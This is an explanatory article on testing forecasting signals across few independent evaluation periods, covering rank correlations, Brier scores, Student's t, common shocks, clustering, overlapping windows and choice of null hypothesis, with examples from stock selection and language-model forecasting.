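# Testing a forecasting signal on a handful of independent evaluation periods

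## Signals, cutoff dates and the test to be made

A forecasting signal is a number, available at one date, that should predict an outcome at a later date. For instance, a firm's ratio of book value to share price may predict its stock return over the coming year, and a language model's probability may predict whether a ceasefire will hold. To test a signal, researchers usually pick a past date, compute the signal from information available then, and compare it with what happened next. Such a test may cover thousands of cases but only four or five dates. Cases at the same date are exposed to the same events, so the number of dates limits what the test can establish.

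Suppose an analyst has a signal for several hundred firms. On 31 December of each year from 2020 to 2024, the analyst ranks the firms by the signal, and a year later ranks them again by their stock return over that year. Each 31 December is a *cutoff date*, the date after which no information may enter the forecast. The *horizon*, the time from the cutoff date to the outcome, is one year. An *evaluation period* runs from a cutoff date to the date its outcomes are known, so there are five. A *unit* is one case forecast at a cutoff date, here one firm. For each cutoff date, the analyst computes a *date-level score*, a single number for how well the signal predicted the outcomes across all units. Here the scores are rank correlations, and their mean is 0.04.

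| Cutoff date | Outcomes read | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2020 | 31 December 2021 | 0.08 |
| 31 December 2021 | 31 December 2022 | 0.02 |
| 31 December 2022 | 31 December 2023 | 0.06 |
| 31 December 2023 | 31 December 2024 | −0.01 |
| 31 December 2024 | 31 December 2025 | 0.05 |

### Three kinds of date-level score

To compute a rank correlation, the analyst ranks the firms by signal and by return, then takes the ordinary correlation of the two lists of ranks. If five firms rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by signal and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 by return, the rank correlation is 0.8. Complete agreement gives 1, complete reversal gives −1, and a signal with no information gives values scattered around 0. Investment researchers call this kind of correlation, taken across units at one date, an "information coefficient". *Signal Correlation, IC, and PnL Dependence* (2026) cites 1989 work in which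 Grinold expressed a portfolio's expected return as the product of volatility, the information coefficient and the forecast score. *AlphaDiverse* (2026), on language-model agents that search for stock signals, uses one version based on raw values and another based on ranks, and averages each over dates.

An average correlation of 0.04 is respectable in stock selection. Zhang, Guo and Cao (2020), in *Information Coefficient as a Performance Measure of Stock Selection Models*, put a "stellar" model at 0.05 or 0.1. A signal with a correlation of 0.04 ranks two randomly chosen firms correctly only about 51 times in 100, but it is useful because an investor holds many firms at once. Zhang and colleagues show that the gap in average outcome between the top and bottom fifths of firms, ranked by signal, is about 2.8 times the correlation, in standard deviations of the outcome. At 0.04, the gap is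 0.11 standard deviations. If yearly returns differ across firms with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, that is more than three percentage points a year.

A cross-sectional slope is the coefficient *b* from regressing outcomes on the signal at each date, *y* = *a* + *b*·*x* + error, with one observation per unit. It is the expected difference in outcome between two units whose signals differ by one. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the outcomes and divided by that of the signal, so the slope and correlation are equal if both variables are first rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Without rescaling, the slope and correlation can rank the years differently. A year in which returns are twice as dispersed has twice the slope at the same correlation and signal dispersion, and so counts for more in an average of slopes.

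For forecasts that state a value or a probability, the natural score is the difference between their loss and a benchmark's. A loss function turns each error into a penalty. The usual one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 either way. The date-level score is the benchmark's average loss minus the average loss of the signal-based forecasts, so a positive score means that the signal helped.

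The subtraction matters because some dates have easier questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that a forecaster who knows only how often such events happen expects a Brier score of 0.25 on even-odds questions and 0.0475 on events with a 5 percent chance. A raw score would therefore make a year full of rare events look like good forecasting. A benchmark on the same questions removes much of that effect, and it can be hard to beat. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared neural-network forecasts of the S&P 500 stock index with the naive forecast that tomorrow's value will equal today's. The naive forecast had the lower squared error over 966 trading days.

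### From five scores to a test

Five other years would have given an average different from 0.04. The standard error estimates how much such averages vary. It is the standard deviation of the scores, *s*, divided by the square root of the number of scores, *n*. In the example, *s* is 0.035, so the standard error is 0.035/√5, or 0.016. The formula assumes that the scores are independent.

A standard deviation of 0.035 is low compared with those of real signals. Zhang and colleagues collected 22 series of information coefficients from industry studies, most of them for single stock characteristics between 1978 and 2009, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.067 to 0.19. In all but one series, the standard deviation was roughly three or more times the mean. About 95 percent of the variability came from changes between dates and very little from the limited number of stocks, so adding more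 firms would hardly have reduced it.

A test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the signal has no information and its scores average zero in the long run. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), published by the American Statistical Association, informally defines the p-value as the probability, under a stated statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Here, it is the probability that a signal with no information would produce an average at least 0.04 away from zero, in either direction. It is not the probability that the signal is worthless. A large p-value does not show that the signal is worthless either, because even a large effect can produce a large p-value in a small sample. With five dates, the p-value also depends heavily on the statistical model. Common methods applied to the five scores in the table give p-values from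 below 0.0001 to 0.125 because they make different assumptions about how the scores vary.

The *size* of a test is how often, over many uses, it rejects the null hypothesis when the signal has no information; it should equal the stated level, such as 5 percent. Its *power* is how often it rejects when the signal has information of a given strength. When power is low, a failure to reject is only weak evidence that the signal has no information. In the S&P 500 comparison, the Diebold–Mariano test, which tests whether the mean loss difference is zero, gave statistics of 1.35 and 1.15 for the two kinds of network, below the roughly 1.96 needed to reject at the 5 percent level. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* correctly concludes that this result is not evidence that the networks were as accurate as the naive forecast, because the test set was too weak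 to reveal a difference in either direction.

A test can easily have the wrong size when dates are few. Suppose the analyst divides the average score by its standard error. If the scores were normally distributed and the analyst knew their true standard deviation, this ratio would follow the standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis, and any value beyond 1.96 in either direction would be significant at 5 percent. But the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation from the same five scores, so the estimate is imprecise. If the scores are normally distributed, a 95 percent confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.021 to 0.102. When the five scores happen to fall close together, the standard error is too small and the ratio too large.

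The remedy dates from 1908, when Student (the pen name of the statistician William Gosset) published *The Probable Error of a Mean*. The paper derives the distribution of the distance between a sample mean and the true mean, measured in sample standard deviations. For normally distributed observations, this distribution depends only on the number of observations, not on the unknown true standard deviation. It has fatter tails than the normal distribution. For samples of ten, the odds that the sample mean is no more than 1.3 sample standard deviations above the true mean are about 550 to 1, whereas the normal curve gives about 7,000 to 1.

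The modern form of this curve is Student's *t* distribution. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, which for an average is the number of scores minus one, because the deviations from the mean sum to zero and the last one therefore follows from the rest. In the table from NIST (2015), the US standards institute, the 5 percent threshold is 2.78 for five dates, compared with 1.96 for the normal distribution. The ratio in the running example is 2.53, which exceeds the normal threshold but not the correct one. The threshold is 4.30 for three dates and 2.09 for twenty. An analyst who used 1.96 would reject a true null hypothesis about 12 percent of the time with five dates and 19 percent with three.

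Student's *t* still assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution. Student acknowledged that a small sample cannot reveal the distribution it came from, but thought that only a very extreme departure from normality would lead to serious error. A forecasting signal that works modestly in most years and fails badly in a rare one departs from normality in this extreme way, and five ordinary years would not show it.

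### Why dates are scarce

Independent evaluation periods are scarce partly because they can't overlap. Fifty years of data contain fifty separate one-year periods but only ten five-year ones, and few signals have fifty years of data behind them. *Quant 4.0* (2023) described "alternative data", meaning sources other than company accounts and market prices, such as news and satellite images, as a concept about a decade old. A yearly signal built on such a source would have had at most ten cutoff dates, and fewer once the analyst had set aside some years to build it. Many researchers test on even less data. *Large Language Model Agent in Financial Trading* (2024), a survey, found that studies of language-model traders had a median test period of 1.3 years, which is long enough for only one yearly evaluation period.

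Language models are harder to test because their training text may contain the outcomes. If a model's training data run to the end of 2024, a good score on questions about 2023 may reflect recall. A fair test can use only events after the training data end, and that date is uncertain. Paleka and colleagues report that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the day of a mid-November Biden–Xi meeting when the prompt said its cutoff was in November, though they acknowledge that it may have guessed from earlier reports. They regard a model's release date as the safe bound. By that rule, a model released in January 2025 had only one complete one-year evaluation period by December 2026.

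The shortage would disappear if a model could, when told to, ignore everything it learned after a chosen date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with 477 questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Of these, 201 had resolved before any of the models' training cutoffs and 276 after all of them. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. The models averaged about 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243, so the two sets were about equally hard.

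The paper is inconsistent about the 0.11. In one table it is the score of models under the instruction, but in a figure the score is 0.11 without the instruction and 0.13 with it. Elsewhere Li and colleagues estimate that the instruction closed 48 percent of the gap, which would put the score under instruction higher still. Whichever score is right, the models did much better on questions whose answers they could have seen. The most persuasive evidence comes from questions about the last quarter of 2024, which came before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions whose answers neither could have seen. Reading the models' written reasoning would not have exposed the problem, because more than 98 percent of the reasoning texts did not refer to anything after the imposed date.

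Memorization may explain only part of a signal's accuracy. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) used a language model's reading of company transcripts to predict firms' capital spending, and the forecasts still had predictive value after the training cutoff (a *t* statistic of 3.44). The extra accuracy associated with memorization was no longer detectable, but this result is weaker evidence because the measure of memorization barely varied after the cutoff. A researcher with data only from before the cutoff could not have told how much of the signal's accuracy would remain after it.

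Another way to get more dates is to train a separate model for each one. *DatedGPT* (2026) does this with yearly cutoffs, training every model from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (word fragments), a small fraction of what leading models use. When the models had also seen later text, the resulting portfolio's Sharpe ratio (its return relative to its variability) rose from 3.20 to 3.65. Another model family in the comparison also improved, but a weaker one, ChronoGPT, did not. With a series of dated models, a researcher can place several cutoff dates in the past. Paleka and colleagues recommend disjoint test periods, each with its own cutoff date, so that an event such as the 2024 US presidential election is an unknown in only one of them.

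## What makes evaluation periods independent

Two evaluation periods are independent if a lucky score in one doesn't change the chance of a lucky score in the other. The standard error of 0.016 in the running example is valid only if the periods are independent. Units at the same date are not independent, and windows that share months usually aren't either. Even windows with no months in common can be dependent if one long event spans them.

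### Common shocks

Suppose a signal ranks energy firms near the top at one cutoff date, and the oil price then doubles. Energy firms rise together, so the date-level score is high, but a single event produced hundreds of correct rankings. A *common shock* is an event like this that moves the outcomes of many units together. A unit's *loading* is the strength of its response to the shock.

A simple model shows how the shock enters the score. For each unit at a given date,

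*y* = *β*·*x* + *λ*·*f* + *e*

Here *y* is the outcome, *x* the signal, *λ* the loading and *e* the noise peculiar to that unit. The size of the shock, *f*, is the same for every unit at the date and averages zero over many dates. The signal's true information is *β*. If the analyst rescales the signal to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across units, the cross-sectional slope is simply the average of *x*·*y*. Substituting the model into that average gives

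*b* = *β* + *k*·*f* + noise

where *k* is the covariance between signal and loading. It is positive if the signal favors units that gain from the shock, and zero if signal and loading are unrelated. The noise has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*N*, where *N* is the number of units and *σ* measures the variability of individual cases, so it fades as the analyst adds units. The term *k*·*f* does not fade, because every added unit went through the same shock.

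If the shocks at *T* dates are independent of one another, the average slope has variance

*k*²·Var(*f*)/*T* + *σ*²/(*N*·*T*)

Only adding dates can reduce the part of the standard error that comes from the shock. Suppose *σ* = 1 and *k*·*f* has a standard deviation of 0.1. With five dates and 100 units at each, the standard error of the average slope is 0.063. It falls to 0.047 with 1,000 units and 0.045 with 10,000, which is almost the lowest possible with five dates. Using ten dates instead of five, with 1,000 units at each, lowers it to 0.033.

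Andrews (2005), in *Cross-Section Regression with Common Shocks*, worked out when the usual tests remain valid with data from only one date. The ordinary *t* statistic is correct if the shock does not affect the estimated coefficient in large samples (in the model above, if *k* is zero). Otherwise the *t* statistic grows without limit as the sample grows, even for a signal with no information. In the numerical example, a typical shock moves the slope by 0.1, while the standard error computed from the units is about 1/√*N*, so the *t* statistic is about 3 with 1,000 firms and 10 with 10,000. *Estimation with Aggregate Shocks* (2020) finds a similar problem in a model of portfolio choice, where estimates that use only differences between units are biased and do not converge to the true values as the sample grows.

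An analyst can reduce *k* by removing known loadings, for instance by ranking firms only against others in the same industry. This protects the score from industry-wide shocks, but not from shocks the analyst did not anticipate.

### How many cases a date is worth

Medical statisticians faced the same problem in trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. Patients at the same clinic resemble each other, so 100 patients from one clinic provide less information than 100 patients who each come from a different clinic. The clinic is a *cluster*, a group of observations that may be correlated with one another but that the analyst assumes are independent of other groups. In a test of a forecasting signal, a cluster is usually all units at one date.

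The loss of information depends on the intracluster correlation *ρ*, which *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* defines as the variance between clusters divided by the total variance, between and within. With *N* units per cluster, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent units by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (*N* − 1)·*ρ*

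With 1,000 firms per date and a *ρ* of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. Five dates supply 5,000 cases, which divided by the design effect are equivalent to about 455 independent ones. As *N* grows, the equivalent number approaches but never exceeds *T*/*ρ*, here 5/0.01 = 500. Treating the 5,000 cases as independent would make the standard error 3.3 times too small, and a test at the 5 percent level would reject a true null hypothesis about 55 percent of the time.

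The design effect and the common-shock model give the same variance. In the model, *ρ* = *k*²·Var(*f*) / (*k*²·Var(*f*) + *σ*²). Even a *ρ* as small as 0.01 means that common shocks move the slope with a standard deviation of about 0.1, as in the example above, which is ordinary for stock signals. Zhang and colleagues collected standard deviations of 0.067 to 0.19, and squaring them gives a *ρ* of roughly 0.0045 to 0.036. One date therefore gave at most as much information as about 220 independent firms for the steadiest signal and about 28 for the most erratic.

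Researchers who plan trials know this ceiling well. In *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) planned a trial of breastfeeding support with 40 teams of midwives, 20 in each arm, to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40 to 50 percent with 80 percent power. With a *ρ* of 0.005, 22 mothers per team would have been enough, but with a *ρ* of 0.07 no number of mothers would have been enough, and the smallest detectable rise was 12 percentage points. A typical signal test has only a handful of dates, and trials with that few groups are even more limited. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* calculates that with five clusters per arm, a trial cannot reach 80 percent power for an effect of half a standard deviation once *ρ* exceeds 0.079, even with infinitely large clusters.

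### Overlapping windows

An analyst can get more cutoff dates from the same years, but their outcome windows will overlap. Instead of ranking firms every 31 December, the analyst in the running example could rank them at the end of every month from December 2020 to November 2025, still with a one-year horizon. That would give 60 cutoff dates, with the last outcomes read in November 2026. But the windows that start in December 2020 and January 2021 share eleven of their twelve months, and the full span has room for only five complete windows that don't overlap.

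How much information the 60 scores contain depends on how fast the signal changes. If the ranking of firms stays the same and monthly returns are independent, neighboring scores have a correlation of 11/12, or 0.92, and the average of all 60 is as precise as the average of 5.4 independent scores. If the signal instead reshuffles the firms completely every month, each score tests a new ranking, and the scores are nearly uncorrelated even though their windows overlap.

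For signals in between, suppose the signal's correlation with its own value *j* months earlier is *φ* to the power *j*, and the horizon is *J* months. If the signal has no information, the variance of an estimate from overlapping windows, relative to one from separate windows, is approximately

1/*J* + (2/*J*²) × the sum of (*J* − *j*)·*φ*ʲ for *j* from 1 to *J* − 1

When *φ* = 0, the ratio is 1/*J*, so for a one-year horizon, monthly cutoffs give twelve times as much information as yearly cutoffs. When *φ* = 1, the ratio is 1 and the extra cutoffs add no information. The table applies the formula to 50 years of monthly data. A *φ* of 0.991 is typical of stock-market valuation ratios, such as price relative to average earnings over ten years.

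| Horizon | Separate windows | Worth of monthly windows, *φ* = 0.991 | Worth of monthly windows, *φ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50 | 52 | 73 |
| 5 years | 10 | 12 | 37 |
| 10 years | 5 | 7 | 34 |

For a valuation ratio and a five-year horizon, moving from 10 separate windows to nearly 600 overlapping ones adds as much information as two more separate windows would. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020), in *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, found the same pattern when they simulated 50 years of monthly data. Estimates from overlapping windows varied less than estimates from separate windows when *φ* was 0.7 or 0.9, but about as much when it was 0.99.

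Overlap can also increase the bias of the estimate itself. Boudoukh and colleagues studied regressions that use a signal such as the dividend yield to forecast the return on a single asset. These regressions are known to be biased. When the price rises, the return is high and the yield falls. A yield above its sample average has to fall at some point in the sample, often because the price rises, so high yields seem to predict high returns even when they don't. The researchers proved that this bias is larger with overlapping windows than with separate ones at every horizon longer than one period, by up to about 20 percent in theory, even though overlap provides more observations. In simulations with 300 months of data, a 60-month horizon (so only five separate windows) and a *φ* of 0.95, the bias was 29 percent larger.

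Correcting for the bias greatly weakens a well-known result. In data for 1947 to 2009, the uncorrected coefficient of stock returns on the dividend–price ratio grows steadily with the horizon and is large at five years, but the corrected coefficient is small. The bias matters less for a signal that ranks many firms against each other, because it arises only when surprises in the signal coincide with surprises in returns. A ranking by valuation could have some of this bias, while a ranking by a language model's reading of company news probably has less.

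The usual correction for overlap is the Newey-West standard error, which requires estimating the correlation between scores from the same few years. Britten-Jones, Neuberger and Nolte (2011), in *Improved Inference in Regression with Overlapping Observations*, avoided part of this estimation by rewriting the regression of overlapping long-horizon returns on a signal as a regression of one-period returns on a transformed signal. The coefficient is identical, but the correlation created by the overlap is gone. In their simulations, the resulting confidence intervals contained the true value at a rate much closer to the stated one than the usual intervals did, especially when the horizon was long relative to the sample.

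A one-year return is the sum of twelve monthly returns, so an analyst with five yearly windows can also look at 60 monthly results. The average is no more precise than before, because it uses the same returns. But if the monthly results are independent, the analyst can estimate the average's standard error from 60 numbers instead of five, and the 5 percent threshold for the *t* statistic drops from 2.78 to 2.00. Some outcomes can't be divided this way, such as whether a ceasefire holds for a year.

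A large dataset can contain few independent evaluation periods. In *Accounting for News*, Wang, Rachev and Fabozzi (2026) used a language model to measure how much of a stock's price move the text of a company filing accounts for, and what happens to returns and sales afterward. Their data cover 406,000 firm-days from 2014 to 2023, but they note that a decade holds about ten separate one-year periods and five two-year periods, so their standard errors at these horizons rest on few independent observations. Their main standard errors allow for correlation between days up to 300 trading days apart, but two-year windows can overlap when their start dates are up to 504 trading days apart. They also run other checks, including a bootstrap over blocks of calendar quarters, but those use the same five two-year periods.

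Wang and colleagues also had to separate the fitting data from the evaluation data. To predict a quarter, their main method excludes from fitting that quarter and every month whose outcome window could overlap it. The gap is two months for outcomes measured over a week and 26 months for outcomes measured over two years. This keeps information about the outcomes being predicted out of the fitting data, but it does not add evaluation periods.

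A language model's training data can overlap with nearly all the evaluation windows. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026) counts a monthly window as coming after a model's training cutoff if the window *ends* after it, so at a twelve-month horizon, a window can count even if it starts almost a year before the cutoff. The paper reports that only two twelve-month windows lie wholly after its Claude model's cutoff, and none lie wholly after GPT-5.4-mini's. If the two windows start a month apart, they share eleven months and amount to little more than one evaluation period.

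### Choosing the starting month

The 60 monthly cutoffs can be split into twelve tests with five separate windows each. One test uses every December cutoff, another every January cutoff, and so on. Nothing about the signal makes December a better choice than any other month, and the twelve averages will differ because their windows begin and end at different points in the market's ups and downs.

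In *Talking to Digital Twins*, Bowles, Duch and Sorescu (2026) had a language model imitate financial commentators on the social network X and asked every imitation daily whether to buy, hold or sell each of 429 large US stocks. The signal is the share of buy recommendations minus the share of sell recommendations. To predict returns over the next ten trading days without overlap, they placed cutoff dates ten trading days apart, then repeated the test from each of the ten possible starting days. On average, a signal ten percentage points higher went with a return 44.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher, but the figure ranged from 33.9 to 54.6 depending on the starting day.

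A researcher who tried all ten starting days and published only the best result would have overstated the average by almost a quarter. Averaging over all of them, as Bowles and colleagues do, removes the temptation to pick the best. It is also slightly more precise because it uses every window. In the running example with an unchanging ranking, one starting month gives five independent scores, and all twelve together give the 5.4 calculated above. An analyst who chooses December before seeing any results also has a valid test, though a less precise one.

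The analyst can't count the twelve tests as twelve confirmations. Bowles and colleagues tried four versions of their signal, and all 40 of the ten-day coefficients were positive and significant at the 10 percent level, but they acknowledge that the samples are not independent. The earliest windows begin around the start of March 2026 and the paper is dated 30 July, so each of the ten samples has at most about ten windows, and all ten cover the same few months.

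The significance of the individual coefficients is also doubtful. The standard errors allow for correlation between observations of the same stock, but not between stocks on the same date. Bowles and colleagues chose this pooled regression partly because it keeps the whole cross-section of stocks, which may give it more power than a method that reduces each date to one number. By the common-shock formula, that gain is real only if the signal is unrelated to the stocks' loadings. Otherwise the extra stocks shrink the reported standard error without making the estimate much more reliable.

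### Separate windows that are not independent

Evaluation windows that don't overlap can still be dependent if a shock lasts longer than one window. Suppose technology shares boom for five years and the signal favors technology firms. The five yearly windows share no months, but *f* is positive in all of them. The model's variance formula assumes independent shocks, so it understates the variance. If each year's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the next year's, and the correlation halves with each further year, the average of five scores is only about as precise as the average of 2.2 independent ones.

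Dependence between years is hard to detect from the scores alone. With only five years, an estimate of the correlation between neighboring years has a standard error of about 0.45. A steady boom also makes the scores more alike, which lowers their standard deviation and raises the *t* statistic. The low standard deviation in the running example could mean that the signal is unusually reliable or that the years 2021 to 2025 were unusually similar. To find out, the analyst would need to know which firms the signal favored and what moved them, or have data from after the boom ended.

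A signal that hardly changes between periods raises a different problem. Suppose 20 countries are ranked by the quality of their institutions, and the ranking is used to predict economic growth in five separate periods. The ranking is nearly the same each time. If the shocks are independent, the five scores are five tests of whether *these* top-ranked countries tend to grow faster than *these* bottom-ranked ones. But some countries grow faster for lasting reasons unrelated to institutions, such as oil or a rich neighbor. A few of them may be near the top of the ranking by chance, and they will raise the score in every period.

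In the model, this adds a lasting advantage to each unit's outcome. If these advantages have standard deviation *s* and are unrelated to the signal except by chance, they shift the slope by an amount with a standard deviation of *s*/√*N*. This is 0.22·*s* for 20 countries and 0.03·*s* for 1,000 firms with independent advantages. If both the signal and the advantages differ mainly between twelve industries, the effective *N* is closer to 12 than to 1,000. The shift is identical at every date, so averaging over more dates doesn't reduce it, and it doesn't show up in the spread of the scores.

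Industries mattered in the test by Bowles and colleagues. They gave each stock another stock's complete signal history, recalculated the average coefficient, and repeated this 10,000 times. When they exchanged histories among all 429 stocks, the coefficients centered near zero, and the *p*-value of the real signal was 0.0018 or lower. When they exchanged histories only within twelve industries, the scrambled signals still had an average coefficient of 25.3 basis points at the ten-day horizon, more than half of the real signal's 44.4. The *p*-values rose to 0.027 at ten days and 0.064 at five. Much of the signal's apparent skill at choosing stocks therefore came from favoring the right industries during a few months of 2026, and there are far fewer industries than stocks.

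Forecasting questions can depend even more heavily on a single event. Paleka and colleagues describe a system with a September 2024 cutoff that has to answer many questions about US politics and the economy in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. Suppose that each of 1,000 questions has an 80 percent chance of "yes" if one candidate wins and 20 percent if the other does, and that the election is a coin toss. A forecaster who treats it as a coin toss answers 0.5 to every question and has a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A forecaster who assumes that the first candidate will win answers 0.8 and scores about 0.16 if that happens and 0.52 if it doesn't.

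The reckless forecaster is worse on average, at 0.34, but has an even chance of looking much better on 1,000 questions. More questions of the same kind would not reveal the gamble, because they all depend on the same coin toss. People do gamble this way. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer.

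This is why their advice to use disjoint test periods includes changing the cutoff date. An analyst might keep the September 2024 cutoff and sort the questions by the quarter of 2025 in which they resolve. The four windows don't overlap, but the election winner is unknown at the cutoff for all of them, so a forecaster who guesses the winner correctly does well in each. With a second cutoff in January 2025, every forecaster can know who won, and the score depends on what was still uncertain at that date.

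## Whether the signal worked on these dates or would work on others

In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster who bets on an election winner does forecast well in a year when the bet is correct. Whether that success should count as statistically significant depends on the test's null hypothesis. "The signal has no information" can mean that it failed on the observed dates or that it would fail on average over many dates, and the same data can reject one version and not the other.

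### Three null hypotheses

Let *m* be the score that a date would give with an unlimited number of units. In the model of the previous section, *m* = *β* + *k*·*f*, so each date has its own *m*. With five dates, an analyst can test three hypotheses:

| Null hypothesis | Formula | What could have turned out differently |
|---|---|---|
| Every-date null: no association on any observed date | *m*₁ = *m*₂ = *m*₃ = *m*₄ = *m*₅ = 0 | The noise of individual units |
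| Observed-average null: no association on average over the observed dates | (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + *m*₃ + *m*₄ + *m*₅)/5 = 0 | The noise of individual units |
| Long-run null: no association on average over the wider run of dates | *E*(*m*) = 0 | The noise of individual units and the common shocks |

A test of the every-date or observed-average null holds shocks such as oil prices and elections fixed. It compares the result with what would have happened in the same years if individual firms had had different luck. The noise from that luck shrinks as the analyst adds firms, so one large cross-section can be enough to reject either null. A test of the long-run null must also allow for years with other shocks, and nobody can estimate Var(*f*) from a single date.

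In the earlier case of 1,000 firms, a shock moves the slope of an uninformative signal by 0.1. A test that holds the shock fixed gives a p-value of 0.002. The rejection is correct, because the signal and the outcomes were correlated this year. If the analyst knew that shocks typically move the slope by 0.1, the standard error for the long-run null would be 0.105 and the p-value 0.34. That knowledge has to come from other dates, similar signals, or an assumption that *k* is zero.

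Theoretical work on common shocks makes the same distinction. Andrews finds that regression estimates from one cross-section have a well-behaved distribution only after recentering. *Nonparametric Regression with Common Shocks* shows that, under certain restrictions on the shocks, an estimate that assumes no particular shape for the relationship converges to the expected outcome *given the shocks that occurred*. Adding units brings the estimate closer to the relationship in the year sampled, which may differ from the long-run one.

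In the running example, the choice of null changes the result. Suppose there are 800 firms at each date. If the signal were unrelated to returns, each rank correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.035, and the average of five would have a standard error of 0.016. The observed average of 0.04 is 2.53 standard errors from zero. This standard error follows from the number of firms, so the normal threshold of 1.96 applies, and the analyst rejects the observed-average null with a p-value of 0.011. The standard error computed from the spread of the five scores also happens to be 0.016, so the ratio is again 2.53. But the analyst had to estimate this standard error from five numbers, so the threshold is 2.78, and the analyst does not reject the long-run null.

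Five scores are too few to rule out common shocks, even though the two standard errors agree, which means the scores vary no more than firm-level noise would make them. The confidence interval for the scores' standard deviation extends to 0.102, so common shocks could still typically move a score by almost 0.1.

Rejecting the observed-average null also rejects the every-date null, because five zeros must average zero. A joint test of the every-date null divides each score by its standard error, squares the ratios and adds them. The sum here is 10.4, below the threshold of 11.1, so the joint test does not reject the null at the 5 percent level (p = 0.065). This test is sensitive to departures in either direction at any date, so it has less power than a test of the average when most scores are positive.

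### When a common shock cancels

One date can sometimes support a conclusion about other dates if the analyst compares two forecasters who were equally exposed to the shock. Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023), in *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, extend to several dates a test that they had developed for a single cross-section. The single-date test starts from a factor model, which splits each forecast error into a response to the common shock and a part peculiar to the unit. For two forecasters of the same unit,

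*e*₁ = *λ*₁·*f* + *u*₁ and *e*₂ = *λ*₂·*f* + *u*₂

If the loss is the squared error, the difference in loss is

*e*₁² − *e*₂² = (*λ*₁² − *λ*₂²)·*f*² + 2*f*·(*λ*₁·*u*₁ − *λ*₂·*u*₂) + (*u*₁² − *u*₂²)

The middle term averages out over many units because the *u*'s are positive as often as negative. If both forecasters have the same exposure to the shock on every unit, the first term is zero. That leaves only the difference in unit-specific accuracy, which does not depend on the size of the shock. The analyst can then use the variation among units to test for a difference. The result holds on other dates if the forecasters' unit-specific accuracy stays the same.

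If exposures differ, the null that takes the shock as given and the null that averages over possible shocks become separate hypotheses. Write *A* for the average of *λ*₁² − *λ*₂² and *D* for the expected average of *u*₁² − *u*₂². Then

- conditional null: *A*·*f*² + *D* = 0
- unconditional null: *A*·*E*(*f*²) + *D* = 0

Suppose *A* = 1, *D* = −1 and *f*² averages 1, so the two forecasters are equally accurate in the long run. Forecaster 1's average squared error is lower by 0.96 in a calm year with *f* = 0.2 and higher by 3 in a turbulent year with *f* = 2. With thousands of units, a test would show that one forecaster was more accurate in almost every year. That result would be correct for the year tested, but which forecaster was more accurate would depend on the size of that year's shock.

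Qu and his coauthors applied the single-date approach to short-term earnings forecasts from six brokerage firms. If a recession lowers earnings everywhere and no broker foresaw it, it adds the same surprise to every broker's errors. That surprise cancels when the brokers are compared, so the comparison depends on how well each one knew the individual companies. If one broker had expected the recession, its errors would be affected differently and the shock would no longer cancel. The shock also fails to cancel between a signal-based forecast and its benchmark when the signal favors firms that gain from the shock.

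In simulations by Qu and colleagues, the single-date test rejected a true null 4.0 to 5.2 percent of the time, close to the intended 5 percent, when identical shocks entered both forecasters' errors. When each forecaster had separate shocks, the test rejected true nulls too often, so they left it out of their power comparison for those designs.

Equal exposure may be uncommon in practice. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues, 2024) compared growth forecasts by the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for 29 countries, and IMF inflation forecasts with a naive benchmark for 127. In both cases, the differences in loss moved together strongly across countries. If the exposures had been equal, the shocks would have largely canceled and left little common movement. An analyst with only one date cannot check whether the same units move together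 repeatedly.

### What a few more dates add

With several dates, the analyst no longer needs the shock to cancel. Qu and colleagues divide the dates into blocks of one or more, average the loss difference within each block, and apply Student's *t* test to the block averages. Two blocks are enough for a valid test at the 5 percent level if the averages are approximately normal and independent. Their variances may differ, but unequal variances tend to make the test reject less often than intended.

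They present this as a test of equal accuracy in *every* block, but the statistic is based on the average over blocks. Akgun and colleagues object to the same construction for groups of countries. If one forecaster is better for rich countries and the other for poor ones, the differences can cancel, and the test can miss both differences. Opposite results in different years would cancel in the same way. The average is the right thing to test if the null is equal accuracy in the long run. A shock that affects all units makes the block averages vary more, which increases the standard error, as it should.

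Akgun and colleagues avoid the cancellation by testing all groups jointly, much like the sum of squared ratios above. They report good results in their own simulations, but Qu and colleagues found that with 50 dates, the version that allows for common shocks rejected a true null 12 to 29 percent of the time, even in a design borrowed from Akgun and colleagues. Detecting differences that cancel requires estimates of how the groups vary together, and those estimates are poor when there are few dates.

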